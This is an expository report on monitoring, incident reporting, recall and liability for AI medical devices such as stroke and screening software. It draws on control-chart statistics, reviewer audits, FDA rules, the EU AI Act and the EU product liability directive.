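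- a miss adds ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.693, because a miss is twice as likely at a sensitivity of 80%
- a catch adds ln(0.8/0.9) = −0.118, because a catch is slightly less likely at 80%

The score starts at zero and never goes below it, so a long run of good results can't hide a later decline. A single miss raises the score to 0.693, and six catches in a row bring it back to zero. If the alarm is set at 3, five consecutive misses trigger it, as does a larger number of misses spread among catches.

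With the alarm limit at 3, the chart takes an average of about 53 true cases to detect the fall to 80%. If sensitivity is still 90%, it raises a false alarm about once every 630 true cases. A common textbook approximation gives 46 and 440 because it assumes the score lands exactly on the limit, but a miss usually carries it past. Raising the limit to 5 increases the detection time to just under 100 true cases and the gap between false alarms to roughly 5,000.

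How long this takes depends on how quickly cases arrive. One hospital might have 10 true cases a month, while twenty hospitals pooling their data would have 200.

| Alarm limit | Hospitals | Average time to detect the fall | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | One | 5 months | 5 years |
| 3 | Twenty | 8 days | 3 months |
| 5 | One | Nearly 10 months | Over 40 years |
| 5 | Twenty | 2 weeks | About 2 years |

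A limit of 3 is reasonable for the single hospital, which would wait most of a year to detect the decline with a higher limit. The pooled chart would give four false alarms a year at a limit of 3, and each could send twenty hospitals looking for a fault that doesn't exist. At a limit of 5, the pooled chart still detects the decline in two weeks. Any delay in obtaining ground truth adds to these times, so even a pooled chart for breast screening could detect a decline two years late.

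Pooling also reduces the number of patients missed before an alarm. At 80% sensitivity, a tool misses about 5 more patients in 53 than it would at 90%. If each of the twenty hospitals relied on its own chart with a limit of 3, together they would miss about 100 additional patients by the time every chart had raised an alarm. They would miss about 10 if they used the pooled chart with a limit of 5.

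But the pooled chart works well only if the decline affects most of the hospitals. If sensitivity falls to 80% at one hospital because of its new scanner, the pooled figure falls only to 89.5%, and the chart is unlikely to signal the decline for a very long time. Each hospital therefore also needs its own chart.

The hospital also has to choose in advance how large a fall to look for. If sensitivity fell only to 85%, a chart designed to detect a fall to 80% would need more than 100 true cases to detect the change with the alarm threshold at 3. Gomon, Nelissen and Putter (2022), in *CGR-CUSUM*, warn that poorly chosen settings can cause false alarms and long delays. They developed a chart that estimates the size of the change from the data, and tried it on a Dutch register of joint replacements.

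Even a well-designed chart misses some declines. *KAISEN* (2026) tested CUSUM charts on clinical risk models for 16 diseases, introducing a shift partway through each of 48 runs. At the most sensitive setting, the charts detected 41 of the shifts but raised 59 false alarms. At the least sensitive setting, which had a stricter alarm limit, they detected 38 and raised 11 false alarms, but the average detection delay doubled.

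Feng and colleagues compare charts that track average accuracy with charts that apply a stricter test of whether the model is overconfident about any group of patients. Average accuracy is easier to explain to a hospital's managers. The stricter test can detect a change sooner, but an alarm may mean only that the model was overconfident about a small group from the start.

### Checking whether reviewers catch errors

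Many safety arguments rely on a person reviewing the software's outputs. At the November conference, Schabacker questioned how much protection this review gives, since a hospital can't tell from a radiologist's brief glance at an image how often reviewers catch serious mistakes.

The share of outputs that reviewers change doesn't show how accurate the software is. If they change only 1%, the software may be very accurate, or the reviewers may hardly be looking. Very short review times are a warning sign, but a reviewer can look at a wrong answer for a minute and still accept it.

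To estimate the share of errors that reviewers catch, an organization can give a random sample of approved outputs to independent experts, who judge each case before they see what the software or the reviewer decided. Suppose reviewers correct 30 errors in a month and approve 4,000 outputs. The experts examine 200 of the approved outputs and find 3 errors, which suggests about 60 errors among all 4,000. The reviewers would then have caught 30 of 90 errors, or a third. With only 3 errors found, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 70%. If the audit continued for six months with the same results each month, the range would narrow to roughly 24–46%.

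The hospital can get an answer sooner by planting errors, as airport security does when it adds images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. The software would occasionally show the reviewer a deliberately wrong output, then reveal the test as soon as the reviewer signed off, before anything reached the patient's record. If the software can't guarantee that planted errors will stay out of the record, it is safer to use archived cases. To estimate a reviewer catch rate near 50% to within 10 points, the hospital needs about 96 planted errors, spread over many reviewers and weeks.

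Errors planted in an audit should resemble the software's real ones, because reviewers may easily spot an absurd answer and still miss a plausible one. They should also be rare, since reviewers who see many errors may become more suspicious than usual. Staff who know about the audits may pay more attention every day, which is good for patients but makes the measurement less representative of ordinary work.

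An audit should also count the correct outputs that reviewers wrongly changed. A hospital that tracks only missed errors may push its reviewers to overrule the software too often. The share of errors that the audit finds reviewers catch should replace the share assumed in the maker's assurance case. If that case assumed that radiologists would catch 90% of the tool's mistakes and they actually catch a third, the tool may not be safe enough to use as planned.

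### What the AI Act requires

Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to set up post-market monitoring in proportion to the risks. The provider must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, so a notified body can examine it before the system goes on sale. Makers of medical devices can include this work in the monitoring that device law already requires.

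The word "actively" means that a provider that only waits for complaints would not comply. But Article 72 sets no minimum number of cases, no maximum delay and no size of decline that must trigger action. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, due in September 2027, could fill some of these gaps.

The provider also depends on its customers for data. Deployers must monitor the system according to its instructions and tell the provider about risks, but the Act doesn't clearly oblige a hospital to follow up patients the system cleared. A provider could therefore formally comply with Article 72 even if its data left out almost all the cases the system missed. It could avoid this by writing a random audit into the instructions for use or by paying some hospitals to run one.

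### The FDA and industry

The FDA has no equivalent general rule for AI, and in 2025 it was still asking how to monitor these products. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) asked companies, hospitals and others which measures they use, where their data come from, what triggers a closer look, and how they balance expert review with automated monitoring. Comments closed on 1 December 2025. The agency said the request was for discussion and did not propose any policy change.

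Device makers replied that existing controls are enough, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association pointed out that the FDA's quality rules already require every maker to monitor feedback, handle complaints, deal with faulty products and make improvements. Olympus, an endoscope maker, added that manufacturers already analyse device logs as well as complaints. The industry is right that a second set of procedures could duplicate work, and a maker could easily add a control chart to its existing quality system.

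This argument is weak because complaints come from people who have noticed a problem. A radiologist may report a false alarm, but nobody will report a missed cancer until someone finds it. Device logs record what the software did, not whether it was right. The existing rules therefore allow for monitoring but don't ensure that makers obtain ground truth. The Health Innovation Alliance, whose members include patient advocates and health care providers, also favours existing tools, but would accept mandatory studies after release for high-risk products.

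The FDA can already order such studies for some devices under Section 522 of the federal device statute. The power covers Class II and III devices in certain categories, including those whose failure would probably have serious health consequences. A cancer detector could qualify. But the FDA issues these orders to individual manufacturers for particular devices. Coleman and Pencina (2025) report in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* that the agency describes its authority as limited and lacks the resources to use it much more widely.

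Coleman and Pencina propose a voluntary system run by hospitals, product makers and health-record suppliers. Products whose outputs are inherently unpredictable would have their performance monitored in use. Other products that adapt to new data would periodically repeat their original tests, at longer and longer intervals if the results stayed stable. Repeating old tests takes little effort and can help hospitals detect changes in a model, but not changes in their patients, since the test data stay the same. To detect those, hospitals would need to add recent cases of their own, which the proposal allows but does not require.

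### Slow progress on active surveillance

A national system could pool data as the twenty hospitals do in the example above. In 2012 Congress told the FDA to extend its active surveillance of drugs, which searches health records and insurance claims as described in the first section, to medical devices. Twelve years later the device system had not begun operating, according to *FDA Has Begun Building an Active Postmarket Surveillance System* (2024), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

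The FDA funded a coordinating centre in 2016, and the centre had a working data network by 2021. In October 2023 it hired a contractor to prepare for surveillance of two products, a flexible tube for viewing the small intestine and robotic devices for removing gallbladders. The plan required data from at least two organisations. The centre and its contractor began approaching 14 organisations in February 2024, and one had agreed by April.

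Money was part of the problem. FDA officials estimated that the system would cost $8 million a year and planned to spend $5 million of the agency's existing budget on it. Each organisation that supplied data would cost between $600,000 and $1 million a year.

The other difficulty was working out which device a patient had received. Manufacturers must put a unique identifier on most devices, but hospitals and insurers seldom copy it into their records, and the FDA can't make them do so. For AI, researchers would also need the model version and the alert threshold, or they might average the results of a good version with those of a bad one.

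The FDA's latest attempt at monitoring focuses on AI. On 3 December, ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI-enabled devices perform in real use. According to Yesil (2026), a group of US hospitals will advise on the project, ECRI will analyse 12 months of data, and the results will appear in independent reports and on public dashboards. Recruitment of hospitals runs until March 2027, so a full year of data from all of them is unlikely before 2028. ECRI also collects reports of individual incidents involving AI, but the contract is meant to measure performance over time.

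Public results would help hospitals choose between products, and would let a small hospital learn of a decline in performance that might take months to show on its own chart. But the hospitals that volunteer will probably be those that already have good data and staff who check the software, so their results could make a product look safer than it is in a hospital with neither. ECRI could reduce this bias by recruiting small and rural hospitals and paying for the staff time they need to find missed cases.

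## Reporting incidents and withdrawing systems

Monitoring measures how a system performs across many patients. Incident reporting begins with one patient whom the system may have harmed.

### A missed stroke

A man arrives at a hospital at night with a weak arm and has a CT scan. The hospital uses software that looks for blocked arteries in the brain and alerts the stroke team. It doesn't flag his scan, so the scan waits in the ordinary queue, and the radiologist who eventually reads it reports it as normal. By the next afternoon the man can't speak. A second scan shows a large stroke, and a senior radiologist who reviews the first one sees the blockage.

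The hospital first has to save the evidence: the original scan, the software's output, the model version, the alert threshold, and the times the scan reached the software and the radiologist. Some systems overwrite their logs, and a maker that runs the software on its own servers could replace the model that same night. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) recommends also keeping records of design changes, safeguards and approvals, because the cause may lie in how an organisation managed the system.

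An engineer can then run the same version on the same scan. If it misses the blockage again, the model probably can't recognise it. If it flags the blockage this time, the scan may have arrived late or incomplete, or the alert may have gone to a phone that nobody was carrying. Each fault needs a different repair.

Next, the hospital has to judge whether the software contributed to the harm, though it may never know for certain. The clot might have done its damage before anyone could remove it, and the radiologist could have spotted the blockage without an alert. US law therefore requires a maker to report if its device "may have caused or contributed to" a death or serious injury. The information can come from any source, according to the FDA's *Attachment C*, a summary for its inspectors. The hospital should report its suspicion promptly and leave the question of cause to the investigation.

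The maker then investigates, works out whether patients elsewhere are at risk, and corrects the software or takes it out of use. The maker can also ask its customers to rerun old scans to find other strokes the software missed. Some of the patients who had those strokes may still need treatment to prevent another.

### The FDA's deadlines

The FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* sets these deadlines, which run from the day the hospital or maker becomes aware of the event.

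| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Death | FDA and the maker | 10 working days |
| Hospital | Serious injury | The maker, or the FDA if the maker is unknown | 10 working days |
| Maker | Death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction | FDA | 30 calendar days |
| Maker | Event that calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health | FDA | 5 working days |

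The man in the example survived with a serious injury, so the hospital has to report the case only to the maker. If the hospital and the maker each take the full time allowed, the FDA will learn of the case about 44 days after the hospital did. If the maker decides that its software did not contribute to the injury, the FDA may see the case only in the hospital's annual summary, due on 1 January.

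If an AI system misses a blockage but a doctor catches it in time, the hospital does not have to report the near miss. The maker must report it as a malfunction if a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury. But a maker that advertises a sensitivity of 90% can argue that missing one blockage in ten is normal performance. A system that missed twenty in a hundred would clearly be faulty, but each miss would look the same as an expected one.

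### Article 73 of the AI Act

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or probably did, and within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death, and 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which broadly means a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states. The provider may send an incomplete report first and add to it later.

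The provider must then investigate. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. It can notify them and release an urgent fix on the same day, provided it keeps a copy of the old version. The authorities have seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures, which can include a recall.

The Act required the Commission to publish guidance on these duties by 2 August 2025. On 26 September, the European Commission's announcement *AI Act* (2025) presented a draft and a reporting template and invited comments until 7 November. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) notes that the draft still contained many placeholders and that the final version was expected to apply from August 2026. The EU has since postponed the high-risk rules, so Article 73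 will probably have no practical effect until December 2027.

The draft defines causation broadly, so a wrong AI analysis counts as a cause even if the harm follows only after a clinician acts on it. The Commission applies the same reasoning to a loan refused because of a flawed AI assessment. A provider therefore couldn't avoid reporting just because a person made the final decision.

For medical devices, however, Article 73 covers only breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The maker of the stroke software would report the man's injury under device law, which sets deadlines of 15 days for most serious incidents, 10 for a death or an unexpected serious decline in health, and two for a serious public health threat. Article 73 might apply if the software missed strokes much more often in one ethnic group and this amounted to unlawful discrimination. The narrower duty spares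 makers from reporting the same injury twice. But a single patient's case will rarely reveal discrimination, so a maker that doesn't compare results between groups is unlikely to find anything to report under Article 73.

A similar limit applies to Annex III systems whose providers already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws.

### Why AI errors go unreported

The missed stroke looks like the radiologist's mistake because his name is on the report, and colleagues reviewing the case may not check whether software processed the scan first. Fear of lawsuits also discourages everyone involved from saying much.

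In 2026 ECRI published a survey of 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the previous year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. These figures aren't error rates, because a respondent who saw one wrong output counts the same as one who saw a hundred. The 35% who were unsure may be the most worrying result, since finding errors is a large part of the respondents' jobs.

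Reporting forms make the problem worse. People filing FDA reports choose from a list of problem codes, many written for hardware. In a 2026 count across all devices in openFDA, the agency's public data service, the most common code was for implants that fail to bond with bone. "Computer Software Problem" appeared 11,850 times, and a code meaning no appropriate term was available appeared 15,295 times. A reporter could file the missed stroke under incorrect results or readings, but that code would also cover a faulty glucose strip.

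Some faults can't be detected from a report about one patient. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that puts a patient's risk of disease at 80%. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the model may still be right, because one in five patients with that risk should be healthy. If it gives the same 80% to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is badly wrong, but no report on a single patient would show that. Doctors may also stop using a poor tool without reporting it.

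Counts of incident reports are hard to interpret without counts of uses. A product with 40 reports from two million scans has 2 reports per 100,000, while one with 10 reports from 100,000 scans has five times that rate. Comparing these rates would still be misleading if one maker's customers reported incidents more diligently than the other's.

### AI devices in the FDA's database

Babic and colleagues studied MAUDE, the FDA's database of device reports, for 2010 to 2023 and linked 943 reports to 823 AI devices that the FDA had cleared. Two products, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose meter, accounted for 594 of the reports. The researchers warn that these products aren't necessarily the worst, since their makers may report more conscientiously.

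None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event. Investigators need the location because a model may fail at one hospital and work at another. The date was missing from 298 reports (32%), compared with 22% of device reports in general, and 610 reports did not say whether the person reporting was a health professional.

The recorded event type was also often unreliable. Makers filed 91% of the reports as malfunctions and only two as deaths, and in both of those the family or the report indicated that the device was not responsible. In another report, a heart-scan analysis wrongly came back negative, and the patient then developed serious chest pain and needed urgent treatment. The maker blamed its analyst, not the software, and the researchers consider "injury" the wrong label. But FDA rules count user error as a possible cause, and a wrong result can harm a patient whether a model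 or an analyst produced it. The researchers' proposal for independent investigation of serious cases is more persuasive, because here the maker decided what had gone wrong with its own product.

*Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) found that 108 of 429 reports on AI devices, or 25%, were potentially related to the AI. Another 148 contained too little information to tell.

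Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* describes reports to the FDA about dozens of AI devices, including a heart monitor said to have missed abnormal heartbeats. Such reports are allegations, useful mainly for deciding which products to investigate.

The FDA announced that a new system, AEMS, would replace MAUDE in May 2026. AEMS brings together reports on different kinds of product and makes them easier to search, but it cannot supply dates or locations that nobody recorded. According to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), it also does not change what companies must report.

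### How often companies comply

Companies don't always report incidents fully, even when the law requires it. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a study of US reporting on medical devices in general. The FDA had let some companies send "incomplete, inaccurate, and delayed" information, and the researchers estimated that this hid at least 12,000 adverse events.

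Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, tried to measure compliance across sectors. They took 480 incidents dated 2020 to 2026 from the AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on news reports, and automatically searched the texts for signs that companies had complied with three sets of rules. They found no evidence of a report to the authorities in 82.9% of the cases to which they applied Article 73.

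That figure is weak evidence of lawbreaking, because Article 73 did not formally apply until August 2026 and news stories seldom mention confidential reports to regulators. The study also found that 87.5% of incidents detected by internal monitoring at least partly met the AI Act's monitoring requirement, against 5.3% of those detected by outsiders. But much of that gap arises because the study counted the method of detection as one sign of compliance. The simpler and more informative result is that internal monitoring had detected only 24 of the 480 incidents, while journalists, users, researchers, regulators or courts had brought the rest to light. The database would also not include the many problems that companies fix before anyone outside hears of them.

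### Mandatory and confidential reporting

Aviation combines compulsory reporting with a confidential reporting system. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an ambiguous approach clearance, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA pilots.

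Since 1976, American pilots, controllers and mechanics have been able to report safety problems to NASA, which runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the FAA and has no power to punish them. NASA removes names before it shares a report. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within 10 days and it involved no crime or accident. Operators must still notify accident investigators of crashes and serious incidents.

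Confidential reporting brings in information that manufacturers could not supply. A radiologist might admit in confidence that she had stopped looking closely at scans the software had cleared, but she would be unlikely to write this on a form that her employer and a manufacturer will read. Confidential reporting also covers near misses, which are more common than injuries. Sidhu and colleagues report that AI has no widely adopted system for collecting reports of near misses. They also cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

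The case for compulsory reporting is that a company whose product is failing has little reason to report it voluntarily, and a regulator can't order a repair without knowing which product or version failed. NASA warns that the voluntary reports it collects can't be used to calculate how often something happens, because nobody knows what share of events people report. Compulsory reports have gaps too, but a regulator can fine a company for failing to report an incident. Under the AI Act, the fine can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

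For medical technology, ECRI runs the nearest equivalent to NASA's system. Its free, confidential Problem Reporting Network has taken reports since 1972, and it now explicitly covers AI errors, including those that staff catch before they reach a patient. ECRI investigates each report, tells the sender what it found, and can alert manufacturers and regulators. Hearing back gives busy staff a reason to report again. But ECRI is not a regulator, so it can't waive a penalty as the FAA can.

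Hospital staff should be able to report mistakes and near misses in confidence, while companies should have to report serious harm and dangerous faults under their own names. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) suggests that a company should report before anyone is known to have been hurt if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and the resulting harm. A fault in stroke software could meet all three conditions. The maker might know that an update had lowered the software's sensitivity, but only the hospitals would know which patients had strokes.

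### What recalls of AI devices show

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records up to November 2024. Companies had recalled 60 of the devices a total of 182 times. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of these recalls. Seventy-nine recalls (43.4%) began within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share for all 510(k) devices. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall.

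The researchers suggest, plausibly, that FDA clearance may miss early failures. But the timing of the recalls is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because many of the devices were new, and one cleared in 2023 could not yet have had a late recall. The count also treats one recall notice covering several devices as several recalls.

By the end of the study, 108 of the recalls (59.3%) were still open, including 20 that had been open for more than three years. The FDA closes a recall only when it is satisfied that the company has made all reasonable efforts to correct or remove the product. An open recall therefore doesn't prove that patients are still at risk, but a hospital can't assume that the fault is gone.

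A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), counted 43 recalled devices out of 903, with a median of 458 days between authorisation and recall. Companies had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. The researchers also searched MAUDE and the safety notices of 18 European countries, and found no matching report or notice for 22 of the 43. The search relied on product names, so it may have missed some. Even so, incident reports alone would apparently have given no warning of about half the recalls.

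*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 5.2% of AI devices had adverse event reports and 5.8% had been recalled. Both rates were lower than those for other 510(k) devices, though errors in diagnostic software are also harder to notice.

### Who can take a system out of use

The hospital can switch off the stroke software immediately, and a maker that runs it on its own servers can switch it off for every customer. Regulators usually act later. The FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)* explains that makers carry out almost all recalls voluntarily. If a device will probably cause serious harm or death and the maker doesn't act, the FDA can order the maker to stop distributing it and to tell hospitals to stop using it. The agency can later turn that order into a compulsory recall.

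In a recall, the maker may remove the product or repair it where it is. The FDA calls such a repair a correction, and for software it usually means an update. Class I is the FDA's most serious class of recall but its lowest-risk class of device. A maker must report a correction or removal within 10 working days of starting it if the aim is to reduce a risk to health, but updates that only improve performance are exempt. A maker could therefore be tempted to describe a safety fix as an improvement, and Lee and colleagues could not count fixes that nobody had labelled as recalls.

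The maker also has to check that the recall has worked. The most thorough way is to contact every customer. Software makers could check cheaply by reading the version number from each installation, although they would still need to phone customers whose computers have no network connection.

### When switching off is risky

Before suspending the stroke software, the hospital has to consider what will replace it. Suppose scans wait 30 minutes on average without the software. With it, flagged scans wait 10 minutes and the others 32, because flagged scans jump ahead. Radiologists working alone miss 5% of blockages. With the software, they miss none on flagged scans but 15% on scans it has cleared, because they look at those less carefully. A fault has reduced the software's sensitivity from 90% to 60%.

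| | Average wait for a patient with a blockage | Blockages missed altogether |
|---|---|---|
| Software working normally | 12 minutes | 1.5% |
| Software with the fault | 19 minutes | 6% |
| Software off | 30 minutes | 5% |

Switching the software off would prevent one missed blockage per 100 patients, but patients whose blockages radiologists find would wait longer for treatment, and brain tissue dies during the delay. The hospital might do better to keep the alerts and have a second radiologist promptly read every unflagged scan for a suspected stroke. If the fault affects only one scanner, the hospital can suspend the software for that scanner alone.

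Radiologists may be worse without the software than they were before it arrived, though the bottom row assumes they are just as good. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that doctors at four Polish centres found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those done without it afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the fall. But if radiologists in the example now missed 8% of blockages without the software, switching it off would be worse on both measures than leaving the faulty version on.

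Staffing also makes it hard to withdraw a system quickly. A hospital that has cut its night shift because the software sorts the queue can't restore the shift in an hour. It needs an agreed source of extra readers, such as a neighbouring hospital, and regular practice at working without the software.

### Bringing a system back

When the FDA closes a recall, it has concluded that the correction has reached customers. A hospital still needs evidence that the corrected version works on its own scans.

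The maker should first explain the fault and show that the new version finds the blockage in the man's scan. Because that is only one case, the new version also has to pass the same tests as any other update, on scans the developers have not used. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 10% of blockages on the affected scanner, the hospital needs to test it on about 30 scans with blockages, and it has to find all of them. If the hospital sees 10 such patients a month, collecting new cases would take three months, but archived scans from several hospitals with the same scanner could provide them in a day.

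Testing on archived scans doesn't check whether alerts reach the stroke team, so the hospital should also run the new version silently for a few days and send test alerts to the phones the team carries. It can then turn the software on during the day, when more radiologists are available to catch mistakes, before relying on it at night.

Sometimes engineers can't find the cause of a failure. With a learned model, they may know only that it fails on certain scans and that retraining seems to help. The hospital could still return the software to use if the test results are good, but a second radiologist should read the unflagged scans until there have been enough new stroke cases to confirm those results.

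## Liability for harm and its effect on safety evidence

If a hospital's stroke software misses a blockage, the patient may need care for the rest of his life. He can seek payment for that care through up to three kinds of claim: negligence, strict product liability and breach of contract. The rules differ between countries, but the outlines are similar.

### One missed stroke, three claims

To win a negligence claim, the man must prove that someone who owed him a duty of care fell below a reasonable standard and so caused his injury. The radiologist has to meet the standard of a competent radiologist. The senior colleague who saw the blockage the next day would be a useful witness, but she already knew he had had a stroke, which makes a blockage easier to spot. The hospital is normally liable for its employees' mistakes, and it may have been careless itself, for example by ignoring an alarm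 on its control chart. Carelessness by the maker is the hardest to prove because most of the evidence is in the maker's files.

Under strict liability, the injured person has to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless. Strict liability generally applies to companies that make or sell products, not to hospitals that use them to treat patients.

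A contract claim depends on what somebody promised. The man probably has no contract with the maker. In some countries, including Germany, he has one with the hospital, but the hospital promises only competent care, not a correct diagnosis, so he would have to prove much the same things as in a negligence claim. The hospital has a contract with the maker. If the maker guaranteed a sensitivity of 90% in that contract, the hospital could try to recover what it had paid the man, although software contracts often cap the maker's liability.

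| Claim | What the man must prove | Maker's defence | Hospital's defence | Radiologist's defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Carelessness that caused his injury | It tested the software properly and warned that it misses some blockages | It chose an authorised product and followed the instructions | Other competent radiologists would have missed the blockage too |
| Strict liability | A defect that caused his injury | One miss in ten is normal for this product | It did not make or sell the software | The same as the hospital's |
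| Contract | A broken promise that caused his loss | It had no contract with him | It promised competent care, and gave it | His only contract is with the hospital |

All three claims can fail on causation. Mayank Goyal and colleagues pooled five trials of clot removal in 2016. Three months after the stroke, 46% of patients who had the procedure could live independently, compared with 26.5% of those who did not. So of every 100 patients who went without the procedure, 73.5 could not live independently. If the procedure made nobody worse, it would have helped 19.5 of them, or about 27%. Many courts require a probability above 50% that the failure caused the harm, so on these figures alone the man would lose, even if everyone agreed that both the software and the radiologist had failed. Evidence from his own scans might improve his odds. Many US states would also let him claim for the lost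 chance of recovery, but English courts have refused to allow such claims in medical cases.

The AI's output can also affect whether jurors side with a patient who sues a radiologist. Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) gave mock jurors a case in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed. About 56% sided with the patient when no AI was involved, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and 73% when the AI had flagged it. People reading a short description may not behave like a real jury, but a radiologist who expects this reaction has a reason to accept the AI's flags even when they seem wrong, which would add false alarms.

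### The EU's new product liability law

Directive 2024/2853, *Liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2024), makes software a product under the EU's strict liability rules. The 1985 directive it replaces left this unclear. The new rules apply whether the software runs on a scanner, a hospital computer or the maker's servers, and they treat the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. Free, open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

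A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. For a product meant to prevent harm, such as a smoke alarm, courts must also consider whether it failed at that task. A single missed blockage probably wouldn't show that stroke software is defective, since people don't expect it to catch every case. The man would have a much stronger claim if the maker advertised a sensitivity of 90% and the software caught only 60% of blockages on his hospital's scanner.

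To find that out, he can use the directive's disclosure rule. Once he has presented enough facts to make his claim plausible, the court must order the maker to hand over relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The order can cover documents that the maker has to compile, such as a table of sensitivity by scanner. The court must then presume that the software was defective if any of these is true:

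- the maker fails to disclose the evidence
- the software breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm
- an obvious malfunction caused the harm in ordinary use

If the software is defective and the injury is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the injury. If proof is still excessively difficult, for instance because machine learning is complex, the man needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions.

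The man's claim could still succeed under the presumption of causation, because a large stroke is a typical result of an untreated blockage. The maker would probably respond that, based on the clot-removal trials, treatment would have had about a 27% chance of restoring his independence. The directive doesn't settle whether such statistics are enough to rebut the presumption.

The maker can't reduce what it owes the man by pointing out that the radiologist also made a mistake, though it can try to recover part of the money from others afterwards. If a foundation model was the defective component, its developer may also be liable to the man, unless the fault lay in the product maker's design or instructions. No contract term can limit the man's rights against any of these companies.

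### Responsibility after the sale

Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by proving that a defect probably arose after it had released the product. That defence no longer works if the defect was caused by software, updates or a lack of safety updates within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. The directive doesn't require updates, but a manufacturer that leaves a dangerous fault in place may have to pay for the resulting injuries.

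A manufacturer that designs a system that can learn also remains liable if the system develops harmful behaviour. If continued learning or an update changes the product substantially, a new ten-year liability period begins. For injuries that are slow to appear, the limit is 25 years, which could help a woman whose cancer went undetected for more than a decade.

Makers can still defend themselves by proving that the most advanced scientific knowledge accessible to anyone at the time could not have revealed the defect. A maker therefore can't rely on its own failure to look. This is one of the directive's best incentives for gathering safety evidence. According to a Covington (2025) post updated in August 2026, most of the countries that had published laws or bills kept the defence, while Finland's draft leaves it out.

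### What the directive excludes

Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that is not used for professional purposes. Property used only for professional purposes is excluded, so a hospital couldn't claim for a scanner ruined by faulty software, nor could a farmer claim for a crop grown for sale. Discrimination and purely financial losses aren't grounds for a claim by themselves, so people who suffer them have to rely on other laws or on a contract.

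The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that a correction changed this from after 9 December. Products already on the market stay under the old rules, but a substantially modified product counts as newly released, so a major retraining would probably bring older software under the new law. Makers may therefore be tempted to postpone improvements, as they may be under the AI Act's transitional rules.

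### Countries that are late

Each member state has to write the directive into its own law by 9 December. According to Reed Smith, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer, and twelve other countries had draft legislation. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany published its new law on 27 October, but Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

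In a country that is late in putting the directive into national law, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive itself to sue a private company. Courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the person may be able to sue the state for the delay. Someone injured in Spain could therefore have a harder case than someone injured by the same software in Germany.

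National laws may also differ on what a maker must disclose. Covington reports that Denmark's draft expressly allows courts to order new documents compiled from existing information, while Finland's safeguards limit orders to how existing evidence is presented. A Danish patient might therefore be able to obtain a table of sensitivity by scanner that a Finnish patient could not.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

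The European Commission had planned a second law for fault-based claims, including those against hospitals, employers and other deployers. Its 2022 proposal for an AI Liability Directive would have let courts presume causation under certain conditions and order AI providers to produce evidence, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it expected to drop the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states, as Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) reports. It formally withdrew the proposal that October.

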